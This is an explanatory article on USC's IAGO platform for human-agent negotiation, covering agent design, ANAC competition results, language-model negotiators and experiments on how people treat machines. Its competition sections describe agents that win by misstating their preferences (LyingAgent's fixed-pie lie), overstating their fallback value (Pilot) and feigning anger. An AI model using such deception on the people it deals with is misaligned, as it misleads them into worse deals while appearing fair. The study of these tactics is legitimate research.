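# IAGO and the study of human-agent negotiation at USC's Institute for Creative Technologies

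## How the IAGO platform lets people negotiate with a program

IAGO (Interactive Arbitration Guide Online) is a web platform on which a person negotiates with a computer program, called an agent. Johnathan Mell and Jonathan Gratch introduced it in 2016 at the Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT) of the University of Southern California (USC). Researchers have since used it for bargaining experiments and an international competition. The early IAGO agents follow hand-written rules and predate the language models that can now discuss a deal in free conversation.

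### The institute and its reasons for building negotiators

ICT opened in 1999 as a university-affiliated research center of the US Department of Defense, sponsored by the Army, according to its *About Us* page. One of its specialties is the virtual human, a computer-generated character that interacts with people. Gratch, a research professor of computer science and psychology, directed this work for years. In *Emotion and Virtual Human Research*, a personal research page, Gratch says the work aims to build characters for training and to turn psychological theories into working programs that experiments can test. The page also announces Gratch's move to Vanderbilt University in fall 2026. Mell wrote IAGO as a doctoral student at USC and later became a professor at the University of Central Florida.

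Both aims apply to negotiation. People learn to negotiate mainly by practicing, and practice is expensive because somebody has to play the other side. *Towards An Autonomous Agent that Provides Automated Feedback on Students’ Negotiation Skills* (Johnson, Gratch and DeVault, 2017) notes that business schools employ dedicated staff to run simulated negotiations. A five-day seminar at the Wharton business school cost $11,000 at the time. The paper also notes that soldiers of all ranks increasingly have to negotiate and that more than 90% of court cases settle before trial. Students also tend to play each case only once. In USC Viterbi's *Let’s Make a (Virtual) Deal*, Peter Kim, a management professor at USC, says they are left wondering how much of the result came from their own choices and how much from their counterpart's quirks. With a program, they could replay the case against the same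 opponent.

To find out whether an angry counterpart gets a better deal, a researcher needs counterparts that differ only in their anger. A human actor would struggle to be that consistent over two hundred sessions, but two agents can share every rule except one. Their rules stay fixed, although their behavior still varies between sessions because they react to what each person does.

Most earlier platforms for automated negotiation, including the prominent GENIUS, were used for programs bargaining with other programs. *Using the Genius Framework for Running Autonomous Negotiating Parties* (Baarslag, Pasman and colleagues, 2019), the platform's user guide, defines a bid as a choice of value for every issue under discussion, so an agent cannot propose a partial deal. Under the default protocol, the parties take turns, and each can accept the last offer, make a different one or end the talks.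 An agent that attempts any other action forfeits the negotiation. Two programs can exchange thousands of offers very quickly under such rules.

Mell and Gratch, in *IAGO*, the 2016 paper that introduced the platform, observed that human negotiators rarely make a complete offer until late and rarely treat earlier, partial offers as binding. Negotiators also hint at what they want in comparative terms, react emotionally and sometimes lie. IAGO allows for all of these behaviors.

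### The multi-issue bargaining task

Most IAGO studies use a version of the multi-issue bargaining task, a game in which two sides divide several kinds of item and each side knows only what the items are worth to itself. In *Grumpy & Pinocchio* (2017), Mell and Gratch used a version with five shipments each of spices and bananas and five bars each of gold and iron. For the person, each shipment of spices was worth 4 points, each shipment of bananas 3, each bar of gold 2 and each bar of iron 1. The agent's values were the reverse, from 4 for iron down to 1 for spices. The two sides had ten minutes to negotiate. If they reached no agreement, each received 4 points, its "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA. Each side knew only its own BATNA.

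Adding the two sides' points from the final deal gives the joint points, which measure how well the pair did together. They depend heavily on who gets what:

| Outcome | Person | Agent | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side takes all of its two favorite items | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Near-even split of every item | 27 | 27 | 54 |
| The person takes everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Each side takes all of its two least valued items | 15 | 15 | 30 |
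| No deal | 4 | 4 | 8 |

In the near-even split, each side gets three of each item it prefers and two of each of the others. This looks fair, but both sides can still do better. If the person trades their two gold and two iron for the agent's two spices and two bananas, they give up 6 points and receive 14, a net gain of 8. The agent also gains 8. Negotiation researchers say a negotiation has integrative potential when such mutually profitable trades are possible.

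To find the trades, a negotiator has to learn what the other side wants. This is hard because many negotiators assume a "fixed pie", in which the other side wants the same things they do and one side's gain must be the other's loss. Negotiators also have a reason to withhold their preferences, since revealing them truthfully helps the other side find a good trade but also helps it drive a harder bargain.

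### What the person sees and what the agent receives

Participants use IAGO in a web browser without installing anything, so researchers can recruit them on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The browser shows a board with the items, a chat window, a character whose facial expression can change, and menus of sentences and emotions the participant can send. The agent is written in Java and runs on a server that exchanges messages with the browser in real time. Researchers can change the items, their values, the time limit and the sentences on the menu.

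Neither side has to wait for its turn. The platform turns whatever happens into one of six kinds of event, and an agent is in essence a set of rules for reacting to them:

| Event | What triggers it | A possible reaction |
|---|---|---|
| SEND_MESSAGE | A side picks a sentence | Answer it, or ask something in return |
| SEND_OFFER | A side proposes a division of some or all items | Accept, reject or make a counter-offer |
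| SEND_EXPRESSION | A side shows an emotion | Change the agent's own expression |
| TIME | A set number of seconds passes | Break a silence or repeat a point |
| OFFER_IN_PROGRESS | A side starts preparing an offer | Hold back, or interrupt before a poor offer arrives |
| FORMAL_ACCEPT | A side accepts a complete division | Close the deal |

Designers usually sort their rules into three policies. A behavior policy evaluates incoming offers and composes outgoing ones, a message policy selects the agent's words, and an expression policy selects its facial expression. One event can trigger all three. If the person asks for most of the gold, for example, the behavior policy may classify the offer as unfair, the message policy may then send "I'm sorry, but I don't think that offer is fair to me", and the expression policy may make the character look sad.

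An offer can cover one kind of item and leave the rest undecided. Agreement to a partial offer is not binding, so either side may later take back what it conceded. The game ends only when both sides formally accept a division that assigns every item.

People speak by choosing sentences from the menu. Some are general remarks, such as an appeal for a deal that makes both sides happy. Others are about preferences and have a fixed structure, so a program can process them without understanding language. They can express that an item is worth more than another, less than another or the same, or that it is the best or the least valued of all. Each of these five relations can be a statement or a question, which makes ten types. The agent, however, can use any reply its author scripts.

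The person also expresses emotions by clicking buttons, which send, for example, an angry or a happy emoticon. When the agent shows an emotion, its portrait changes and an emoticon appears in the chat. The designer can make the agent look angry whenever anger might help it in the negotiation.

Designers have to time an agent's actions more carefully than they would between two programs, because people read offers much more slowly than programs do. A designer may have the character smile, wait a few seconds and then send an offer with a friendly comment. While the agent prepares an offer, the person sees a flashing ellipsis like those in instant messaging.

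IAGO stores every event with a time stamp and a user number. The person can scroll back through earlier offers and messages, and researchers get a full record of the session. Because the researchers set the item values, they can check each statement about preferences against those values and count the lies. This later made the platform useful for studying deception.

### How Pinocchio decides

Pinocchio is the friendly agent that comes with IAGO. Mell and Gratch built it as one of four agents for a 2017 experiment on tone and openness, and it later served as the baseline in the competitions. It never lies, and it assumes the person's statements are true. It asks questions and answers direct questions about its own preferences.

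To work out what the person wants, Pinocchio begins with every possible ranking of the items. Four items allow 24 rankings (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Each statement then removes the rankings that contradict it. If the person says "I like spices best", the 6 rankings with spices on top remain. If the person adds that gold is better than iron, 3 of those survive:

- spices, bananas, gold, iron
- spices, gold, bananas, iron
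- spices, gold, iron, bananas

Pinocchio plans with a single ranking, so it picks the one that would earn it the most points. Iron and gold are worth the most to it, so it picks the first ranking, in which the person values those two least. It keeps this guess until the person makes a new statement, then recalculates. In the 2017 game, the optimistic guess was correct even before the person said anything, because the two sides' values were exact opposites. It would start out wrong in a game where both sides value the same item most.

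*The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations* (Johnson and Gratch, 2020) instead describes the default Pinocchio agent as starting from the fixed-pie assumption, so the name evidently covers more than one version. In *Assessing Common Errors Students Make When Negotiating* (2019), Johnson, Roediger and colleagues built Pinocchio variants with each starting point and found that the starting point affected their offers. A fixed-pie agent splits each kind of item evenly until the person reveals different preferences, so the person can learn little about the agent's preferences from its early offers.

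When people contradict themselves, by mistake or on purpose, no ranking fits everything they have said. Pinocchio then tests whether dropping a single statement would resolve the conflict, starting with the oldest. It discards the first one whose removal works and tells the person which it dropped. If someone says "spices best" and later "bananas more than spices", Pinocchio drops the first claim. If the only remedy is to drop the newest statement, it erases the whole history and tells the person. This would happen after "spices best", "spices more than gold" and then "gold best", because the last claim conflicts with each of the other two. The rule favors recent information, which makes sense if people correct themselves more often than they misspeak.

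Pinocchio makes an offer when the person asks for one, or shortly after it rejects one. It builds deals in small steps, giving the person one more of their presumed favorite item and taking one of its own favorite. If both seem to want the same thing, it tries to split the remaining items fairly.

Pinocchio first tests whether an incoming offer is fair by itself. The agent must gain something, and the person's estimated gain minus the agent's must be less than the number of issues. With four issues, an offer that brings the agent 7 points and the person 10 passes, because the gap of 3 is below 4. If the person asks for two spices in return for one iron, the person gains 8 points and the agent 4, so the offer fails. Pinocchio then applies the same test to the whole board, including everything the two have provisionally agreed. Without this second check, a person could gain 3 points more than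 the agent in each of a series of small deals. Both checks rely on the agent's guess at the person's ranking, so if that guess is wrong, the agent will also misjudge what is fair.

### What the design leaves out

The menus make the experiments easier to control but exclude much of ordinary negotiation. People cannot type arguments, explain their situation or invent a term that the designer did not foresee. Alongside IAGO, ICT ran a more ambitious project, the Conflict Resolution Agent, with which people negotiated aloud. When USC Viterbi reported on it, a human operator still had to press buttons to select its replies, and Gratch called the automated version "kind of dumb". Without speech, IAGO could reach a much larger audience. Free language has since become feasible in this kind of research. On its *HAN 2025 Pilot* page, ANAC, the competition for which IAGO once provided the human-agent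 platform, welcomes developers of agents that negotiate in natural language.

IAGO registers the emoticon people choose to send, not what they feel, and that choice may be as tactical as the agent's own smile. This had not changed much by the time Jahan and Mell (2025) ran the study in *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*. They told participants that an avatar could display their real facial expressions to the opponent, but the platform transmitted no such data and the opponent followed a script. They left real-time emotion recognition to future work.

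For bargaining itself, Pinocchio's reliance on explicit statements is the more serious restriction, because people make few of them. In the 477 negotiations that Johnson and colleagues analyzed, people made about 2 statements about their preferences per session, compared with an average of 9.9 in an earlier collection of talks between humans. IAGO users also made 3.7 offers each, and offers can reveal preferences too. A person who keeps the spices and gives away the iron probably prefers spices, but Pinocchio ignores this evidence. Agents built to bargain with other agents usually use only offers, because their designers dismiss statements as cheap talk.

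Johnson and Gratch tested what happens when an IAGO agent uses both. They recruited 280 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 232 who passed attention checks. Each played a job candidate negotiating salary, bonuses, stock options and vacation days with an agent playing an HR manager. Participants had seven minutes and a BATNA of 6 points. Salary and stock options were equally important to both sides. Both sides could gain by trading bonuses for vacation days, because each step in bonuses was worth 3 points to the candidate and 1 to the agent, while each step in vacation days was worth 1 point to the candidate and 3 to the agent.

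The experiment varied two abilities independently. Half the agents inferred the candidate's priorities from statements alone. For each issue, they counted how often the candidate ranked it above another issue and subtracted how often the candidate ranked it below one. The other half combined this score with a second score based on offers, calculated by dividing the amount of an issue the candidate claimed by the amount left to the agent.

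The second ability concerned the agent's own offers. An agent can usually find several offers that meet its target, and some reveal more about its priorities than others. Half the agents chose offers that revealed as little as possible, with similar levels on all four issues. The other half chose offers that showed their priorities, conceding the most on the issue they valued least and the least on the issue they valued most.

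The agents that read offers ranked the candidates' priorities more accurately, but this did not raise joint points overall. Reading offers helped only when the agent's own offers were uninformative. The 2019 data had suggested a larger benefit, at least on the human side, because people who understood the agent's priorities better also reached deals with more joint points (a correlation of .445).

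Informative offers raised average joint points from 102.3 to 106.2, and the candidates' own points from 36.3 to 40.8. Johnson and Gratch also report that people became worse at naming the agent's priorities when its offers displayed them. That finding needs some caution, because the printed test statistic (F = 1.458) is far too small for the significance level beside it (p = .002), so at least one of the two must be a misprint. People's ratings are consistent with the finding, since they judged the sequence of informative offers less realistic, at 4.5 against 5.0 on a 7-point scale.

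People could have reached better deals without understanding the agent better. Johnson and Gratch point to an old idea from negotiation research, that two sides can find a good trade by trial and error. If an agent keeps conceding on bonuses but not on vacation days, it offers useful trades, and the person only has to recognize a good offer, not know why the agent made it. Among candidates facing agents that read only statements, those who received informative offers were less satisfied with the final deal (5.0 against 5.7), although this combination produced the most joint points of the four. Johnson and Gratch suggest that an agent should state what it is inferring, for instance by asking whether a concession on vacation means that the person cares little about it. Their participants negotiated only once and under a time limit, so people with more practice might learn to interpret such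 offers themselves.

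## What wins against people, and what people like

Mell and Gratch used Pinocchio and three other agents in 2017 to test how tone and openness affect negotiations with people. Research on human negotiators had led them to expect that sharing information would help both sides find a better deal, and that aggression would often make the other side give way. They recruited 196 US residents on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to play one agent in a ten-minute game with the spices, bananas, gold and iron described earlier.

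### Tone and openness

All four agents introduced themselves as "Brad", followed the same rules for making and judging offers, and never lied. They differed as follows:

| | Answers direct questions about its preferences | Reveals a preference only after the person reveals one |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Pinocchio | Merlin |
| Nasty | Grumpy | Rumple |

The friendly agents smiled at good offers, looked sad at poor ones and apologized when they turned an offer down. The nasty agents ignored good offers, looked angry at poor ones and made curt remarks.

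Guarded agents lowered joint points (d = 0.35, or about a third of the typical spread between games), and both the person and the agent lost points. More of these games ran out of time, which left each side with only its BATNA. People sent guarded agents more messages, told them more about their own preferences and showed them more emotion, but ten minutes may have been too short to turn that information into a deal.

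Nasty agents gained a larger lead over the person (d = 0.42). The lead is the agent's points minus the person's, so it also rises when the person does worse. Pinocchio was the only one of the four agents that trailed the person on average. The agents won 30 games and lost 26, and about 140 were tied.

### The first league and the fixed-pie lie

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) had mostly pitted programs against each other since 2010. In 2017 it added a Human-Agent League, which ran on IAGO. According to *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018), designers received Pinocchio's source code and the list of sentences people could send, but not the details of the game. Each agent then played a ten-minute game against each of about 25 people. The game had four kinds of item. One was worth the most to both sides, so they had to compete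 for it, but both could gain by trading two of the others.

The organizers gave prizes for points and for likeability, which they measured with three 7-point ratings: satisfaction with the deal, liking for the agent and willingness to negotiate with it again. Five teams entered:

| Agent | Institution | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LyingAgent | USC | Friendly, but misstates its preferences | First for points, 9.64 above Pinocchio |
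| Cena | Southwest University, China | Opens by claiming 90% of the value, makes aggressive remarks and concedes slowly | Second for points, 6.86 above Pinocchio |
| Wotan | Southwest University, China | Opens high, concedes sooner than Cena and makes only complete offers | First entry for likeability, 1.18 below Pinocchio |
| Elphaba | College of Management Academic Studies, Israel | Shows positive or negative emotions depending on how consistent the person's statements are | Second entry for likeability, 1.47 below Pinocchio |
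| Murphy | Özyeğin University, Turkey | Assumes the worst about the person's preferences and tells occasional jokes | No prize |

No entry was more likeable than Pinocchio. Wotan scored more than a full point lower on a 7-point scale, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .068), which shows how little a comparison of two groups of 25 people can establish. The 2.78-point difference between LyingAgent and Cena was not significant either.

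Mell and colleagues link Cena's success to its anger, which fits the 2017 experiment. But Cena also opened with extreme demands and conceded on its own schedule, so the anger may have contributed little. Every comparison in the league has this problem, because the entries differed in many ways at once.

LyingAgent won with the fixed-pie lie, in which a negotiator pretends to want the same items as the other side. Suppose there are four bars of gold and four of iron. Gold is worth 2 points to the person and iron 1, while the agent's values are the reverse. An honest agent would take all the iron and let the person have all the gold. A lying agent says that it also prefers gold, then "gives up" three gold bars and asks for the fourth and all the iron in return.

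| Deal | Person's points | Agent's points, as the person believes | Agent's real points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side takes half of everything | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Honest trade | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Deal after the lie | 6 | 6 | 9 |

In the last deal, the agent keeps the whole gain from the trade and the person gets no more than an equal split would have given, though it looks perfectly even to the person.

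Gratch, Nazari and Johnson had set out the tactic in *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), whose subtitle describes it as a way to win "while seeming like a nice guy". Zahra Nazari then entered LyingAgent in the league, so the winner came from the organizers' own university, where Mell had also built the platform. The organizers kept the game secret, but Nazari probably had more relevant experience than the other entrants.

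An agent has to know what the person wants before it can claim to want the same. In the league, LyingAgent did much worse when it made many offers before hearing the person's preferences, and better when it had heard them. Mell and colleagues found this pattern in a post hoc analysis of only 21 games. Few people lied about their preferences, so the agent could usually rely on what it heard.

When the lie worked, people thought the deal was fair although the real split was closer to 70/30. The other agents tended to be rated less likeable when they took a larger share of the points. LyingAgent's ratings did not fall this way, though they varied widely and were lower on average than Pinocchio's.

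### Favors across several games

A person who plays an agent only once has no chance to retaliate. Mell and colleagues expected the tactics of Cena and LyingAgent to backfire if people met the same agent again, so in 2018 they had each person play three seven-minute games in a row against one agent. *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) reports the results. Ten teams entered, and total points alone decided the winner. The organizers dropped the likeability prize because they assumed that an agent people disliked would do worse in later games.

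The winner, Equalist, came from Bar-Ilan University in Israel. It offered the person a very good deal in the first game in exchange for a very good deal for itself in the second, then bargained hard in the third. Equalist averaged 89.72 points over the three games, compared with 72.82 for Pinocchio, and also finished significantly ahead of the runner-up.

Equalist earned 24.5 points in the first game and 36.1 in the second, which leaves about 29 for the third. The averages across all agents were 24.8, 26.7 and 25.9. Equalist therefore lost almost no ground to its rivals by being generous in the first game, and the returned favor gained it more than 9 points in the second. Mell and colleagues suggest that people understand they owe a favor but do not keep track of its size.

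They also found that agents whose scores varied more from game to game tended to win by more. They acknowledge that this is largely due to Equalist, whose designers intended its scores to be uneven. The correlation therefore adds little to the fact that Equalist won, and it does not show that favor exchange would work for another agent.

The 2018 data suggest that an agent does not always have to choose between winning and being liked. Over 240 sets of games, people liked an agent less the further it finished ahead of them, and more when the pair earned more joint points. But a larger lead went with lower ratings only when the pair had found good trades, not when they had missed them and earned few joint points.

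The analysis even shows higher ratings for agents that won these poorer games, although Mell and colleagues write in their discussion that there was no correlation. They suggest that people who overlook the trades may not notice they are losing. Alternatively, people may care less about an uneven split when there is less to divide, and resent it more when they helped create the extra value and the agent took it.

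On this reading, Equalist avoided the resentment by seeking lopsided deals in the individual games, first in the person's favor and then in its own, without looking for many trades within each game. The data cannot confirm that this is why it won. Losing may make people dislike an agent, or people may bargain differently with an agent they already dislike. Part of the link between losing and dislike also comes from how likeability was measured, since one of the three questions asks how satisfied the person is with the final deal.

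By 2020 the baseline agent also tried to exchange favors. Chawla and Lucas (2020), in *Pilot*, describe how they improved on it and won that year's league, again with three games in a row. In their view, the baseline asked for its favor too early, and when the person agreed, it claimed only one valuable item. Their agent, Pilot, worked differently:

- It encouraged the person to state some preferences before either side discussed offers.
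- It made remarks about building value for both sides, in the hope that the person would be readier to do a favor.
- It then asked for the favor. If the person agreed, it proposed a complete deal that strongly benefited itself.
- When it returned the favor, it started from a reasonable offer and gave up three more items.

Pilot told the truth about its preferences if asked but did not volunteer them. It lied about its BATNA, overstating it by half, to make the person think it could more easily do without a deal. If its real BATNA was 4 points, for example, it would have claimed 6. Its expressions were moderate in the first two games. In the third, when the person had no later game in which to get even, it showed anger whenever it rejected an offer.

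Chawla and Lucas, who were also at USC, give no scores, so the size of Pilot's win and the contribution of each tactic are unknown.

### What the league left untested

In 2017 and 2018, the players were paid online workers whose points earned them tickets in a lottery for $10 bonuses. This gave them only a small incentive to resist a bad deal or check whether the agent was telling the truth. People who negotiate over a salary or a house have more at stake and more time to think. The 2018 games also copied the structure of the 2017 game, including the item that both sides wanted most. Other tactics might win in games with more room for trade.

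The players also could not choose another partner. Outside the laboratory, people can refuse to deal again with a negotiator they dislike, which is the main reason it matters whether they like an agent. The organizers asked people whether they would negotiate with the agent again, but the answer did not affect the agent's score. Mell and colleagues named partner choice as a possible subject for later competitions.

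Later work at USC on agents that converse in free text showed that a tough agent can lose points when people refuse to make a deal. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023), people divided books, hats and balls with one of six agents. Each side could earn up to 10 points and got nothing without a deal. The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate human negotiators, then had copies of it practice against a fixed partner. They rewarded the copies either for their own points alone or for their own points minus a penalty for unequal results.

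The usual practice partner is another copy of the imitator. It had learned from conversations of which about 80% ended in agreement, so it tended to accept even terrible deals, and a selfish agent that practiced against it had no reason to learn to compromise. Chawla and colleagues therefore also trained agents against tougher partners. About 100 people then played against each agent. Three of the six show the pattern:

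| Agent's reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Games without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Own points | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Own points, with a penalty for inequality | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |

The selfish agent trained in the usual way earned the most of the six agents when it reached a deal, averaging 6.96 points. But a fifth of its games ended without a deal, which erased this advantage. Chawla and colleagues prefer the selfish agent that had practiced against another selfish agent, because it produced the most joint points. Toughness made people worse off, but the researchers found no significant differences in the agents' own points.

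### New leagues and language models

The league used IAGO until 2022. ANAC revived the league as a pilot in August 2025, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Montreal. This time the contestants were conference participants, who competed for a share of $1,000 by bargaining with agents on NegMAS, a platform ANAC also uses for negotiations between programs. The two sides took turns making offers for up to five minutes.

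Twenty-seven people played 1,452 negotiations. Hossein Savari of the University of Tehran and Shota Takayama, from a university in Tokyo, shared the prize. Depending on the scenario, only 40% to 49% of negotiations ended in agreement, probably in part because of the scoring. For frequent players, only the three best results in each type of scenario counted, so they could hold out for an excellent deal and lose nothing if the talks failed. The two winners played 177 and 203 negotiations.

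A full edition followed in 2026. According to ANAC's *Call for Submissions*, agents could now send free text with their offers, and designers could build an agent by changing a language model's prompts. The organizers were at NEC, Özyeğin University, Delft University of Technology and Kyoto University, so the league no longer had an organizer from USC. They planned to rank agents by their results against online participants and to evaluate how people perceived the agents. ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) page records that the edition ended in Bremen on August 20, with winners for individual advantage and subjective evaluation. ANAC is preparing another edition for August 2027 in Kyoto.

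Two studies from 2025 suggest that an agent can do well without being aggressive. *An Adaptive Emotion-Aware Strategy for Human-Agent Negotiation* describes a humanoid robot that adjusted its offers to people's emotional cues and bargaining patterns. In a test with 28 participants, the robot scored higher than a baseline strategy and raised joint results without lowering people's satisfaction. The other study was a contest of more than 180,000 negotiations between language-model agents. MIT Sloan reports that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. These agents bargained only with each other, so the result may not carry over to people, but it conflicts with what Cena's success had suggested.

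Gratch and Lucas also helped build ASTRA, a bargaining agent that combines a language model with a linear programming solver (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025). The solver is a program that calculates the best result possible within given limits. ASTRA first interprets what the other side wants and how cooperative it is. The solver then calculates possible counter-offers, and ASTRA chooses among them by weighing its strategy against the chance that the other side will accept. It responds in kind when the other side concedes or takes a tough line.

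In ASTRA, the solver does the arithmetic and the language model handles the conversation. Kwon and colleagues report that ASTRA adapted to changes in the other side's stance and achieved favorable outcomes in simulations and human evaluations. They also propose it as a coaching tool that could recommend offers and give people feedback on their strategy.

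## How people treat a machine as their counterpart

People may concede to an IAGO agent because they want to be fair, fear losing the deal or have misjudged the agent's preferences. Researchers often use simpler games, in which a choice has fewer possible reasons, to test whether people treat machines worse than they treat each other. Celso de Melo, who worked with Gratch at USC and later joined the US Army Research Laboratory, ran many of these experiments.

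### Three economic games

In the dictator game, one player receives money or lottery tickets and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Giving earns the first player nothing, so researchers treat the gift as a measure of generosity. Between humans, the average gift is about 28% of the total.

In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the first player's offer, in which case neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any amount above zero. In practice, people in industrialized societies offer about half, and second players refuse offers of around 20% or less about half the time. The game therefore measures what people consider fair, although the first player may also make a generous offer to avoid being refused.

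In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. One version used at USC had these payoffs:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates** | 6 points each | Person 0, counterpart 10 |
| **Person defects** | Person 10, counterpart 0 | 3 points each |

Defecting pays more whatever the counterpart does, but two defectors earn half as much as two cooperators. Games with this conflict between individual and joint interest are called social dilemmas. Many people cooperate in them anyway, though usually less with machines than with other people. Researchers call this shortfall the machine penalty.

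### Machines as an out-group

People tend to sort others into groups and favor their own. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2014), in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, proposed that people treat "human" as one of these groups and machines as outsiders. In their first experiment, 47 people on Mechanical Turk played the dictator game with agents and with what they believed were other participants. They gave the supposed humans 32.6% of their 20 lottery tickets and the agents 15.4%.

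Group loyalty may not explain the whole gap. Participants knew that nobody would collect the prize if an agent won the lottery, so giving an agent a ticket could not make anyone richer. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* reviews the instructions from more than 160 experiments and reports drastic differences in what happens to a machine's winnings and what participants are told about them. These differences make it hard to compare the size of the penalty between studies.

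In the second experiment, 184 participants at USC's business school each played with a counterpart whose virtual face either matched their ethnicity or did not. Participants gave 20.6% to counterparts they believed were human and 15.4% to agents. They gave 23.3% to counterparts of the same ethnicity and 12.8% to others, so ethnicity made about twice as much difference as being human. The two effects were independent, so a matching face helped agents about as much as it helped supposed humans.

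De Melo and colleagues next created groups through shared payoffs. Six players formed two teams of three, and each participant divided 30 tickets among a private account, a team account and a common account for all six players. The experimenters multiplied tickets in the team account by 2.5 and split them among the three teammates. They multiplied tickets in the common account by 4 and split them among all six players. For each ticket, a participant got back 1 from the private account, 0.83 from the team account or 0.67 from the common account, but the six players together would have earned the most by putting every ticket in the common account.

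The researchers measured favoritism as the percentage of tickets a person put in the team account minus the percentage in the common account. The 116 participants, again from the business school, behaved as follows:

| Teammates | Other team | Favoritism (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Humans | 12.6 |
| Agents | Agents | 14.3 |
| Humans | Agents | 7.8 |
| Agents | Humans | 0.7 |

People favored agents on their own team over agents on the other team. This favoritism disappeared when their teammates were agents and the other team was human, and de Melo and colleagues concluded that loyalty to the team and loyalty to humans had canceled each other out. Their explanation fits less well when people had human teammates and the other team was made up of agents. Both loyalties should then have favored the teammates, and the researchers had predicted strong favoritism, but it was weaker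 than between two human teams.

A final experiment gave 47 people agent teammates of their own ethnicity. Participants showed significant favoritism when the human team was of a different ethnicity, but not when it was of the same ethnicity. De Melo and colleagues took this as evidence that people can favor machines over humans. However, they tested for favoritism separately in each group of about two dozen people and did not report whether the two groups differed.

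### Less mind, less guilt

People may treat machines as outsiders because of how they judge minds. Psychologists find that people judge minds on two dimensions, the capacity to plan and act and the capacity to sense and feel, and credit machines with less of both. People also discriminate against other humans whom they see as lacking these capacities. If a machine has no feelings, taking advantage of it hurts nobody, so people have little to feel guilty about.

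The guilt findings fit this explanation. De Melo and Gratch (2015), in *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines*, found that only envy carried over to machines. A longer article by De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016), *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*, also reports the lack of guilt. On this evidence, people can resent a machine that is better off than they are without feeling bad about exploiting one.

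A separate group, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), also reports in *Algorithm exploitation* that people felt guilty when they exploited humans but not when they exploited AI agents. The group ran nine experiments with five games, according to the abstract reproduced in the NOMIS Foundation's *Ophelia Deroy*. Participants cooperated less with AI agents even though they expected them to cooperate as much as humans would, so distrust does not explain the difference. They cooperated less only when they gained from it. The lack of guilt is a plausible reason, but people may both exploit machines and feel no guilt about it because they believe a machine's losses do not matter.

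Brain imaging offers some further support. In rock-paper-scissors, a region involved in reasoning about other minds became active when people played a human but not when they played a program with a known rule. People also accept unfair offers in the ultimatum game more readily from a computer than from a human, and show less activity in a region associated with negative emotion. But in one prisoner's dilemma experiment that de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch review in *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, people showed the usual difference in brain activity and still cooperated equally with humans and computers.

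If machines suffer because people see too little mind in them, an agent that seems to have more should receive better treatment. De Melo, Gratch and Carnevale (2014), in *The Importance of Cognition and Affect for Artificially Intelligent Decision Makers*, tested this with 187 business students, who made six ultimatum offers to the same agent. Some agents decided for themselves whether to accept, while others threw a die. Half of each kind also showed emotion: anger at very low offers, sadness at moderately low ones and joy when they accepted a fair one. The average offers, as a share of 20 tickets, were:

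| | Shows emotion | Shows no emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 42.1% | 36.5% |
| Agent throws a die | 31.5% | 27.1% |

Both manipulations raised offers, but self-interest could explain much of this. An agent that throws a die is equally likely to accept one ticket or ten, so a larger offer doesn't improve the chance of acceptance. An agent that frowns at low offers hints to the sender what it will accept in the next round. The experiment shows that people respond to signs of a mind, but not that they care more about an agent that has one.

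Researchers at ICT told 202 online participants that a machine could or could not reason, and that it could or could not feel. In the ultimatum game, people offered more to a machine with either ability. They offered 10.0 of 20 tickets if it could reason and 8.6 if it could not, and 10.3 if it could feel and 8.4 if it could not. In the dictator game, the ability to feel roughly doubled the gift, from 4.0 tickets to 7.9, but only for a machine that could not reason.

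The researchers then had other people negotiate on IAGO with agents whose descriptions and dialogue suggested the same four combinations of abilities. All the agents used the same bargaining tactics. Agents presented as able to reason now scored fewer points than the others, 34.1 against 37.1, and the people facing them scored more, 28.8 against 26.7. Presenting an agent as able to feel made no difference to the points, though people sent those agents more happy and surprised emoticons.

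The researchers suggest that people were puzzled by an agent that sounded simple but bargained shrewdly. They excluded 78 of the 226 participants from the negotiation analysis because those people had not engaged with the task, so the result needs repeating. Still, it suggests that what makes people generous in a one-step game may not help an agent in a negotiation.

### What a smile signals

In the IAGO experiment on tone, nasty agents gained a larger lead over people. An expression in a prisoner's dilemma can also reveal what the counterpart is trying to achieve, but its meaning depends on what has just happened. A smile after both sides cooperate suggests that the counterpart wants cooperation, while the same smile after it defects against someone who cooperated suggests that it enjoys exploiting them.

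In their experiment on emotion displays, de Melo and colleagues had business students play 20 rounds with the payoffs shown earlier. A cooperative counterpart showed joy after mutual cooperation and guilt after exploiting the student, while a competitive one did the reverse. Among the 84 students who saw both expressions, those facing cooperative displays cooperated in 69% of rounds, and those facing competitive displays in 55%.

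According to the abstract, people also cooperated more with a human than with an agent that showed the same cooperative displays. The average cooperation rates were 73% with the human and 64% with the agent, but neither the overall difference between humans and agents nor the interaction with emotion was significant. The experiment supports the effect of emotion, but it doesn't establish whether that effect is stronger when the counterpart is human.

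*Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) addressed both questions with a much larger experiment, in which 468 people in the United States and 477 in Japan played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each participant faced a supposed human or a machine, with a face typical of one country or the other. The counterpart's emotional displays were cooperative, competitive or neutral, but it always played tit-for-tat, defecting first and then copying the participant's previous move.

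Emotion had the strongest effect. Averaged over humans and machines, participants cooperated in these shares of rounds:

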